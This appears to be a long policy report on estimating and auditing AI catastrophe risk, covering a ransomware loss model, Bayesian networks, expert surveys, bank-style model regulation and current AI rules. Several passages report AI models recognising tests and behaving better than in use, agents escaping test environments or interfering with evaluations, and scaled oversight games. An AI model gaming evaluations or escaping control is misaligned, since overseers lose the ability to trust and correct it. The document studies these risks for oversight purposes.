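In one scenario, a group of about ten criminals breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software that faces the internet. The group copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money to unlock them and keep the copies secret. The expected loss per year is

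number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues estimate that there are 10 such groups. They started with about 700 criminal teams that use ransomware supplied by larger gangs, and assumed that 200 of these had around ten members. They narrowed those 200 to the 40 percent that attack firms of this size, then to the 40 percent of those that both steal and encrypt data, and then to the 29 percent of those that get in through software flaws. They think the true number could be between 1 and 40.

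Their figure of 200 attempts per group per year is a compromise between three estimates. They thought ten people could manage about 150, while two other calculations gave 350 and 400. Those two calculations already used a success rate of about one in ten, so the estimated number of attempts depends partly on the estimated success rate.

To succeed, the group must complete nine steps that could each fail:

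| Step | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
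| Encrypting files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the middle column gives 6.4 percent. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30 percent of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000. The annual loss is therefore about

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the implied ransom income to the roughly 3,000 people they believe are in the trade. They got $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported for 2024.

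### Adding AI

To estimate the effect of AI, the team used two sets of test problems, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards). For each factor, experts imagined that attackers had a model able to solve a particular problem and every easier one. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. A SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried this for only one step of an attack.

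The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in an online workshop, and then revised them. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts with copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, using five invented professional backgrounds.

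The simulated experts also estimated values for the ransomware scenario. The table shows their most likely values, and the last row is calculated by multiplication, as in the baseline.

| | No useful AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
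| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Expected loss per year | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

The team's simulation draws each factor from its whole range 100,000 times. Its most likely totals are lower, at $103 million for the AI of late 2025 and $196 million for the stronger AI, because the ranges for several steps extend mainly downwards. The 90 percent ranges run from $9 million to $1.7 billion in the first case and from $30 million to $2.9 billion in the second.

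The human experts expected AI to increase the total much more than the simulated experts did, with a difference of over ten times in places. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. It fell in the other two, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a top state unit. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also replaced some wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. That lowers the average even if the attack hasn't changed, so part of the fall was probably an artefact.

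Test scores are also only loosely linked to crime. Neither test measures the ability to persuade a victim to pay. The team used Cybench for that factor because some of its puzzles involve cryptography. The method assumes that a model able to solve one problem can solve all the easier ones, but the best model on BountyBench had solved the problems ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The team's conversion rule treated it as having solved the 14 easiest.

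Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. Their result is also not a probability of catastrophe. The baseline is about 128 successful attacks a year, with an average cost of less than a million dollars per attack. A law with a probability cap would need the chance of a single attack causing, for example, a billion dollars of damage. They acknowledge that their method handles such extremes poorly, because it asks experts about averages and people find it hard to judge rare, very large losses.

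### When one model improves every step

Multiplying many steps makes the result very sensitive to any assumption that affects all of them. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each has a 0.1 chance of success, the probability is

0.1^5 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

If each step has a 0.5 chance, it is

0.5^5 ≈ 0.03, or 1 in 32

Making each step five times as likely made the result about 3,000 times as high. Reasonable people could defend either the lower or the higher probability for a step that nobody has observed. The ransomware scenario has the same problem, despite its better data. Its chance of success is 0.1 percent if all nine steps are at the bottom of their ranges and 43 percent if all are at the top.

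If the errors at different steps were unrelated, some would be too high and others too low, and they would partly cancel out. With AI they are probably related, since one capable model could help an attacker with every step. Suppose an assessor thinks a new model is equally likely to be weak, with a 0.1 chance at each of five steps, or strong, with a 0.5 chance at each. The average chance per step is 0.3, and treating the steps as independent gives

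0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024

But the model is either weak at every step or strong at every step, so the correct calculation averages the two outcomes:

(0.1^5 + 0.5^5) / 2 ≈ 0.0156

This is more than six times as high. The gap grows if a strong model is less likely but more capable. With a 10 percent chance of a model that succeeds at each step nine times out of ten, and a 90 percent chance of the weak one, the calculation that assumes independence gives about 0.0002 and the correct one gives 0.059, roughly 300 times as much. The mistake resembles treating two reactor cooling systems as independent when they share an electricity supply.

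Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect dependencies between factors. In their report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues say this is partly because estimating every correlation could add more uncertainty than it removes. A model with five factors has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten factors has 45. Murray and colleagues account for some dependencies by asking for each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded, and by linking several steps to the same test scores.

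### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which can represent these dependencies directly. Each node in the network's diagram stands for something uncertain, such as the quality of AI-written malware, and arrows show which nodes influence others. Each node has a set of possible states whose probabilities add up to 1. If arrows lead into a node, a table gives the probabilities of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it.

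In the five-step example, one node would represent whether the model is weak or strong, with an arrow to each step. Another arrow could lead from that node to the result of a test that strong models pass 90 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent. Before the test, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6 percent. If the model passes, the chance that it is strong rises from 50 to 82 percent, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 2.6 percent. If it fails, the probability of catastrophe falls to 0.35 percent. The software updates the probabilities throughout the network whenever someone enters new evidence.

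Estimates can draw on test results, attack records and expert opinion. Analysts can weight an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. An estimate of 20 percent with a weight of ten counts as two successes in ten imaginary trials. If 30 real trials then produce 15 successes, the combined estimate is 17 out of 40, or 42.5 percent. The expert's opinion matters less as data accumulate, but for a catastrophe there may never be enough data to outweigh it.

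Jackson, Raman and their co-authors aim to estimate the probability that an AI system has crossed a defined risk threshold. They want this estimate to replace the yes-or-no tests in companies' safety frameworks, many of which depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". They illustrate the approach with phishing and don't propose a definitive threshold.

The tables grow quickly as the network becomes more detailed. A node influenced by ten others, each with two states, needs 1,024 rows, and experts would have to supply many of the numbers. A standard network also cannot contain loops, even though attackers and defenders constantly respond to each other. In the near term, researchers will probably build fairly small networks that answer narrow questions.

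### Bands of risk

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment for AI without trying to calculate exact frequencies. According to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, assessors examine a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how the system's characteristics could lead to harm, and also work backwards from possible harms to the characteristics that would enable them. They consider incompetence as well as competence, since a system could cause harm by writing effective malware or by mismanaging a power grid.

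The assessors then use written standards to place the risk in a band, and they record their assumptions. A report card summarises the results. Because the search follows a list of characteristics instead of a few familiar scenarios, it is more likely to reveal an unexpected route to harm.

Probability bands suit the quality of the evidence, but they make a cap hard to enforce. If the law sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 and an assessment places the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the assessment does not show whether the company complies. Bands are also hard to add up. Ten routes to catastrophe could each fall in a band below the limit and together exceed it.

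### Misuse and loss of control

Analysts can compare the ransomware estimate with years of crime reports, insurance claims and surveys of victims, though these data are poor in places. Criminals rarely reveal failed attacks, victims often keep successful ones quiet, and one industry survey found that the average ransom had halved in a year. Cybersecurity specialists also have a shared list of the steps in an attack, called MITRE ATT&CK. The workshop's participants knew of no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control.

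There have been no loss-of-control catastrophes to learn from, so estimates of their probability rest mostly on argument. In a well-known early estimate from 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for six claims, such as that people will be able to build AI systems capable of planning and acting strategically, and that some of these will seek power in ways their designers did not intend. He put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and later raised it to more than 10 percent. Readers can see which of the claims they dispute, but the six probabilities could not have been calculated from records of past incidents.

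Max Tegmark proposes that before developers release a very powerful system, they calculate the probability of losing control of it. His proposal follows the example of the Manhattan Project, whose physicists calculated whether the first nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere. He calls the probability of losing control the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. He hopes that if several companies calculated it and reached similar answers, governments would have the political will to agree on safety rules.

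Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a start in 2025 by studying games in which one language model tries to supervise another. They compared the models' strength on the Elo scale used in chess. If the supervised system was 400 points stronger, enough to win about ten games out of eleven, they calculated that supervision would succeed between 9 and 52 percent of the time, depending on the game. This method improves on pure argument by combining a theory with real measurements, but someone still has to judge how closely the games resemble an attempt to escape human control. AI developers have nothing comparable to the known laws of physics that the Manhattan Project's physicists could rely on.

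Similar estimates from several companies would be weaker evidence than they appear if the companies used the same theory. A developer that wants to release its system also has a reason to choose favourable assumptions.

### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys skip the individual steps and ask people for the final probability. The answers depend heavily on the question. In the 2026 survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

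1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85 percent

If the experts had the same few disasters in mind under many headings, the total probability of catastrophe could be close to 10 percent. Their separate answers do not show whether they did.

The forecasters whom Noetel cites gave much lower figures. They put the probability of any AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 to 12 percent, which is between 0.03 and 0.17 percent per year if spread evenly. Even the highest of these yearly figures is less than a tenth of the survey's figure of about 2 percent per year for one of the 18 kinds of risk. The forecasters and the survey's respondents may have had different sizes of catastrophe in mind, but this probably does not explain the whole gap.

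The wording of a question can change the probability people give. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others were asked for the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. Answers to the first question also varied widely, and a minority of very high figures raised the mean to about 16 percent.

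A regulator can use such surveys to learn how worried experts are. The surveys are much less useful for deciding whether a company complies with a cap, because they rarely cover a single company's systems and give no reasoning to examine.

### Useful comparisons and false precision

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. In the ransomware estimate, for example, a critic who thinks that 80 percent of the relevant criminals both steal and encrypt data, rather than 40 percent, can change that one figure, which doubles the expected loss. If the estimate had said only that the risk was "significant," the critic would have no specific figure to correct.

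Numerical estimates can also help rank safety measures when the total expected loss is very uncertain. A measure that halves attackers' chance of getting into a network halves the expected loss, whether there are 10 groups of attackers or 40. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop report that two models could give very different annual losses but the same answer about which of three measures would help most.

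The main objection is that a detailed calculation can look more accurate than its inputs. Many workshop participants doubted that the available data justified more complex models, which can be extremely sensitive to poorly supported assumptions. Simulated experts may make the problem worse, because they disagree with each other less than human experts do, and readers can mistake the narrower range of estimates for better knowledge. Using them is also circular, because an AI model helps estimate how dangerous AI models are. A more capable model might have some reason to bias its answers.

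One remedy is to build several models with different assumptions and compare them, as weather forecasters do. If the results agree, analysts can be more confident in them, unless the models all share a mistake. If the results differ, analysts can look for the assumption responsible. The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Rough estimates may be enough to choose between two safeguards, but the workshop report suggests that enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound on the risk.

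### The scenarios left out

Many current models cannot provide that upper bound. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues suggests that they may give lower bounds instead, because they cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, and each missing scenario would add to the total. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has better data and more established categories than most fields, and nobody has an objective test for when a list of scenarios is long enough.

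SaferAI's nine cyberattacks show how the gaps arise. The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed those it considered unrealistic. That is sensible for studying ordinary crime, but unprecedented attacks are among the main things a cap on catastrophe has to cover. The method also struggles with attacks nobody has tried. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase due to AI still gives zero, so analysts would have to invent a starting number.

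For a company subject to a cap of 1 in 10,000 per year, the scenarios missing from its model could easily decide whether it complies. Suppose the model gives a risk of 1 in 20,000. If the model covers half of the true risk, the company is exactly at the limit. If it covers a tenth, the true risk is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. Nobody knows what fraction the model covers, and estimating the listed scenarios more accurately would not reveal it.

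Such a model gives a true lower bound only if its estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high. SaferAI's estimates may be too high because its models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities and that defenders do not improve in response. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimate, while leaving out scenarios lowers it, so the total could be too high or too low.

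## What an auditor could check in an AI risk estimate

Suppose the imaginary AI company, whose legal limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, gives its regulator an estimate of 1 in 20,000. An auditor can check each part of the estimate separately. Some parts are either right or wrong, while others depend on judgement.

| Part of the estimate | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
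| Arithmetic | The working calculation, with all inputs | Whether it is correct |
| Source data | Original records, including those the company rejected | Whether the figures match the records, but often not whether the records suit the purpose |
| Test procedures | The same model version, logs of every run, and permission to repeat tests | Whether testers followed the stated procedure, but not whether the model behaves the same way in use |
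| Expert selection | Names, interests, invitations and individual answers | Whether the process was fair, but not whether the answers are right |
| Model structure | Every assumption, and freedom to change it | Which assumptions decide the result |
| Omitted scenarios | Outside specialists, incident reports and secret intelligence | That a particular scenario is missing, but never that none is |
| Final number | All of the above, and a law that defines which number counts | Whether the stated figure is below the cap, but not whether the true risk is |

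### Arithmetic and data

Arithmetic is the easiest part to check, as long as the company hands over the full calculation and not just a summary. The auditor can rebuild the calculation from its written description and compare the answers. In January 2012 JPMorgan adopted a new risk model for one of its trading units, which roughly halved the unit's reported risk. The unit lost about $6 billion that year. The bank's own investigation found that a spreadsheet had divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the change is 40 percent of the average but only 20 percent of the sum, so the error made the market look half as volatile as it was.

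The auditor can also trace figures back to their sources. If 5 percent of the figures are wrong, an auditor who traces 60 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. Checking whether the company chose the right records is harder. At the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants worried that developers highlight favourable examples and leave out failures, so an auditor also needs to see what the company left out.

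Some gaps in the data are nobody's fault. Public lists of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI was involved. As criminals come to use AI routinely, fewer attacks without it will be available as a baseline. The workshop report suggests that researchers may then have to measure AI's effect by recruiting volunteers and giving only some of them access to a model.

### Test results

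With the right logs, an auditor can establish which model the developer tested, which tools the model had, how many attempts the model made and whether the developer reported them all. Companies report these details differently, and workshop participants thought a standard format would be a useful early improvement. Even a perfect test supplies only part of a risk estimate. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, because a score does not measure how many people would misuse the capability or how much harm they would do.

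A more serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of ordinary situations, but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Out of 1,000 tests, only 100 provide any evidence, and the model has a 37 percent chance of passing all of them. An auditor who applied the rule of three to 1,000 clean results would conclude that the model misbehaves less than 0.3 percent of the time, but the 100 useful results support only an upper limit of 3 percent. The auditor does not know which results are useful, and running more tests will not help if the model recognises every one.

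Auditors can make tests harder for the model to recognise by building them from real requests, and can compare the results with records of the model in ordinary use. Both methods require access to customers' data. Auditors should also keep their logs and grading software on machines that the model cannot reach. In 2026, AI agents at several companies escaped their test environments or interfered with evaluations. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

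Good test evidence also goes out of date quickly. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. By the time a four-month audit ends, the company may have already replaced the model that was audited.

### Expert selection

The choice of experts can matter more than any calculation. Suppose eight experts put a probability at 1 in 100,000 and a ninth puts it at 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 900. If the company had not invited the ninth expert, the average would be 1 in 100,000. An auditor can find out who was invited, who declined, who had a financial interest and whether anyone changed their answer under pressure. For SaferAI's ransomware estimate, an auditor might ask whether the nine specialists who took part differed from the 34 who did not.

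An auditor can also test the experts with questions whose answers are known. If an expert gives 90 percent ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. An expert whose ranges contain it only 10 times is overconfident, and the auditor could insist on wider ranges or give that expert's estimates less weight. But an expert who does well on questions about ordinary cybercrime may still misjudge an unprecedented attack.

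Workshop participants noted that few people know both AI and a specialised field such as virology. Some suggested using generalist forecasters with good records, though nobody has shown that they can estimate a single technical step of an attack. Language models that imitate experts are easier to audit in one respect, because the auditor can repeat the questions with different wording or a different model. The workshop report cites research that found these models to be inconsistent with each other and biased towards well-documented subjects.

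### Testing the structure of a risk model

In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor changes one assumption at a time across its plausible range and recalculates to see which assumptions the result depends on. The imaginary company multiplied three probabilities: a 1 in 100 chance per year that an AI system attempts something dangerous, a 1 in 100 chance that the safeguards fail, and a 1 in 2 chance that a catastrophe follows.

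| Assumption changed | Plausible range | Probability of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous attempt | 1 in 150 to 1 in 60 | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 12,000 |
| Safeguards fail | 1 in 500 to 1 in 20 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 |
| Catastrophe follows | 30% to 80% | 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 12,500 |

Only the assumption about safeguards can push the estimate over the cap by itself, so the auditor should concentrate on it. But the auditor must also change several assumptions at once. If the first and third are both at the top of their ranges, the probability is 1 in 7,500, which is over the cap even with the company's own figure for the safeguards.

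Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. An auditor could rank the factors by their Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs that produced it. If the order changes with every group of experts, the model is unreliable even for identifying the most important factors. If the order is stable, the model is consistent but could still be wrong.

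The workshop's second proposal was partial validation, which tests one piece of a risk model when nobody can test the whole. Suppose the model assumes that AI raises novices' chance of breaking into a practice network from 20 to 40 percent. Researchers could give the task to 100 novices with AI and 100 without. If the results matched the assumption, the measured increase of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Researchers could then reject the claim that AI makes no difference, but they could not distinguish an increase of 15 points from one of 25. Developers already run such studies.

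An auditor of the imaginary company could use staged attacks to test the safeguards and check the middle figure in the calculation. But no experiment can show how often a real failure would lead to catastrophe, so the auditor would have no independent evidence for the last figure.

The third proposal was to use several competing models. Forecasters often average such models and give more weight to those with better records, but models of catastrophe have no record to compare, so someone must choose the weights. One assessor in the earlier example estimated the company's risk at 1 in 20,000 and the other at 1 in 4,000. With equal weights, the average is

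(0.00005 + 0.00025) / 2 = 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700

and the company fails. It passes only if the pessimistic estimate gets a weight of 25 percent or less. This at least turns a vague disagreement into a specific question for the regulator, but the data cannot answer it.

Participants also wanted modellers to keep a register of assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident they are in it. A new attack method or a much more capable AI model would then prompt a review of the assumptions it affects. An auditor can check fairly definitively whether the company carried out that review.

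### Looking for missing scenarios

An auditor can show that a risk estimate is incomplete by finding a plausible route to catastrophe that the company left out. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the estimate is complete, because the auditor may have missed the same routes as the company.

The auditor's specialists can make the search more informative by writing their own list of scenarios before they see the company's. Suppose the company lists 40 scenarios, the specialists list 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The specialists found 24 of the company's 40, or 60 percent. If they found the same share of all scenarios, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have used it to estimate the number of undiscovered faults.

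The estimate assumes that the two groups searched independently and that every scenario was equally easy to find. Both groups will probably think of well-known scenarios and miss strange ones, so the number missing is likely to be higher than estimated. The method also counts scenarios without measuring their probability, and one missing scenario could be more probable than all the others combined.

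This part of the audit also needs the most sensitive access. Intelligence agencies may know about attackers the company has never heard of, and a detailed description of a biological attack could help an attacker. Workshop participants therefore favoured giving the full model to trusted technical bodies and a less detailed version to the public. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor's search because they could not repeat it.

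### Which number the cap refers to

Even if everyone accepts an estimate, whether the company passes can depend on how the law is worded. A careful estimate is a range of probabilities, and a law that requires "a probability below 1 in 10,000" does not specify which figure from the range to use.

Suppose the auditor accepts a range with a median of 10^-5, meaning that the true risk is equally likely to be above or below 1 in 100,000. The 95th percentile is 10^-3, which leaves a 5 percent chance that the risk is above 1 in 1,000. Analysts often describe such a range with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation is

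σ = ln(10^-3 / 10^-5) / 1.645 ≈ 2.8

and the mean is

10^-5 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 10^-5 × 50 = 5 × 10^-4

The mean is 50 times the median, because a small chance of a very high risk adds a great deal to an average. The same estimate therefore gives different verdicts under a cap of 10^-4:

| Figure named in the law | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Passes by a factor of 10 |
| 75th percentile | 1 in 15,000 | Passes |
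| Mean | 1 in 2,000 | Fails by a factor of 5 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | Fails by a factor of 10 |

The phrase "best estimate" would be ambiguous because it could mean the median, the mean or the peak of the distribution (about 1 in 250 million in this case).

The mean is the natural choice if the aim is to limit how many catastrophes happen. Among 1,000 companies whose risks were spread in this way, we would expect about one catastrophe every two years, and nearly 90 percent of catastrophes would come from the 5 percent of companies with the highest risks. A limit on the median would let a company ignore the possibility that it is in that 5 percent. The US nuclear regulator uses the mean for its benchmarks.

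But the mean depends heavily on the least certain part of the estimate. If the company argued that the 95th percentile should be 3 × 10^-4 instead of 10^-3, the mean would fall to about 8.5 × 10^-5 and the company would pass, although the median had not changed. A company could therefore pass when it should fail by overstating its certainty, so under a limit on the mean, the auditor would have to examine the company's uncertainty as closely as its central estimate.

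### Banks' own risk models

Banking regulators have already given legal force to risk models that companies build themselves. Banks must fund part of their business with capital, mostly their owners' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Since the 1990s, international rules have let banks use their own models, with their supervisors' approval, to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. A lower risk estimate lets a bank use less capital, which usually raises its owners' return.

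The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, introduced a check on these models in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day the bank's model gives a loss figure that the bank's actual loss should exceed on only one day in 100. The supervisor compares these figures with the results of about 250 trading days and counts the exceptions, the days when the loss was larger. An accurate model should have two or three exceptions a year. If there are too many, the supervisor can raise the multiplier that turns the model's output into a capital requirement.

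The table gives the current multipliers from the rulebook published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee. The last two columns are binomial probabilities, calculated the same way as the Committee's own.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if losses exceed the figure twice as often as they should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
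| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | Under 0.1% | 3% |

A bad model can easily pass in a given year, and an accurate one fairly often lands in the amber zone, so the rules let supervisors consider other evidence before they penalise a bank in that zone. The test also depends on ordinary conditions continuing. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, some large banks whose models were based on data from calmer markets had dozens of exceptions in a year.

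Regulators also compared the models with each other. In its first study, published in January 2013, the Basel Committee gave large banks the same imaginary portfolios, and the banks' capital requirements for one portfolio ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. In its second study, the Committee broadly confirmed this result and found that the differences typically grew as the trades became more complex. It also warned that imaginary portfolios reveal only potential differences, since banks' real holdings may differ in other ways.

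More recent European results are more consistent. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which repeats the exercise every year, gave the same portfolios to 43 banks in 2023 and 2024, and most of the results were fairly close together, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA 2024 reports* (2025). In another annual assessment, the EBA found that real differences between banks' assets explained most of the variation in their risk weights, the percentages that determine how much capital each asset requires. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) still includes an analysis of outliers and supervisors' responses. Years of comparison seem to have brought the models closer together, though models can also converge on a shared mistake.

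Regulators eventually limited how far a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under reforms the Committee completed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, on which that requirement is based, cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives €80 billion and the bank's models give €40 billion, the bank must use €58 billion. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* compares how the EU, Britain and the United States have implemented this floor and the other reforms, and calls the result fragmented.

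The same reforms abolished banks' own models for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and similar events. Of all the banking models, these most resembled an estimate of AI catastrophe. Banks used them to estimate the yearly loss they would exceed only once in 1,000 years, often from about five years of their own records. The Committee concluded that the models were too complex and their results too hard to compare, and replaced them with a standard formula.

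An AI regulator could run nearly the same comparison exercise by describing one imaginary AI system, with its test results and safeguards, and asking every developer to estimate the risk. A company whose estimate was a hundredth of everyone else's would have to explain why. The regulator could also require a larger safety margin from companies whose forecasts of ordinary incidents had been too low.

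Catastrophes are too rare to provide enough outcomes for a backtest. There is also no standard formula for AI risk that could supply a floor. A bank with a poor model usually has to hold more capital, which is still useful if the model was wrong. An AI company that wrongly passes a cap may have no comparable protection against the catastrophe.

### Who chooses the auditor

AI developers gain from low estimates, which let them release products sooner and spend less on safeguards. Banks have a similar incentive, but they suffer their own trading losses, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. A developer can benefit without lying. If half of all competent assessors would put a developer's risk below the cap, it can commission four independent estimates, submit the lowest, and have a 94 percent chance of passing. Regulators could reduce this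 problem by requiring developers to disclose every estimate they commission.

They could also choose the auditors themselves. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

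Jackson and colleagues list random assignment among ideas worth studying for AI. Workshop participants also thought that no organisation should advise a developer and later audit it. The experiment's lesson applies best to the parts of an audit that a second person can repeat, such as the arithmetic and the tests. If two auditors disagree about the chance that safeguards fail, no new measurement can show which of them was biased.

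An honest auditor can also mislead people if the developer sets the scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to examine only a few controls, finds that they work and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and so would benefit from stricter requirements, but the point is sound. For a probability cap, the scope would have to include every system and every route to catastrophe that the law covers.

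### What current rules ask for

None of the three main sets of rules that developers faced in late 2026 required them to show that a numerical probability was below a limit.

| | What the developer does | What outsiders do | Is a numerical probability required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Models and estimates the most serious risks | Evaluate the model, with some exceptions | No |
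| California's SB 53 | Publishes a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments | No compulsory audit; the developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators | No |
| White House Accord | Sets up safety controls and a team to check them | Assess whether the controls work | No |

The EU Code comes closest. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for estimates of how likely and how severe the main risks are, but these can take the form of a score, a risk matrix or a description in words as well as a probability. It also calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and experts do not agree on what those methods are. An assessor could find that a company had no risk model, which would be a clear failure, but would struggle to prove that an existing model fell short of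 the standard.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk and forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk. A state lawyer could challenge a company that claimed to have run a test it never ran, because the company's records would show whether the test took place. A sincere but badly mistaken estimate would be much harder to challenge, since the law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

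The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. According to Mascellino, it calls for controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The auditor's assessment is close to one an inspector might make under a conduct ban, but controls can work as designed and still leave the risk of catastrophe too high.

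Desai complains that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

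## Using risk estimates to write rules that can be inspected

A risk estimate that is too uncertain to show whether a company has broken the law can still help people write the law. To set a speed limit, for example, engineers estimate how many people would die on a road at different speeds, and a government weighs those estimates against the time drivers would lose at lower speeds. A driver who does 90 kilometres per hour in a 70 zone cannot escape the fine by disputing the engineers' figures. The US nuclear regulator similarly uses its safety goals to judge its rules rather than individual plants. Rule-makers for AI could likewise use a contested probability to set limits, and inspectors could check whether developers stay within them.

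### Estimates behind the limits

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, then relying mainly on the capability threshold to decide whether a developer may proceed. They define a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, so a probability cap is one example. They consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because risk thresholds concern the harm itself. But they think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide individual cases, and much more uncertain than capability test results.

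The rule-maker would first choose a tolerable level of risk. Analysts would then model how AI could cause harm and look for the level of ability at which the risk would become intolerable without further safeguards. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the ability cannot access the model. It can also lead a company to accept far more risk from hacking than from biology without noticing.

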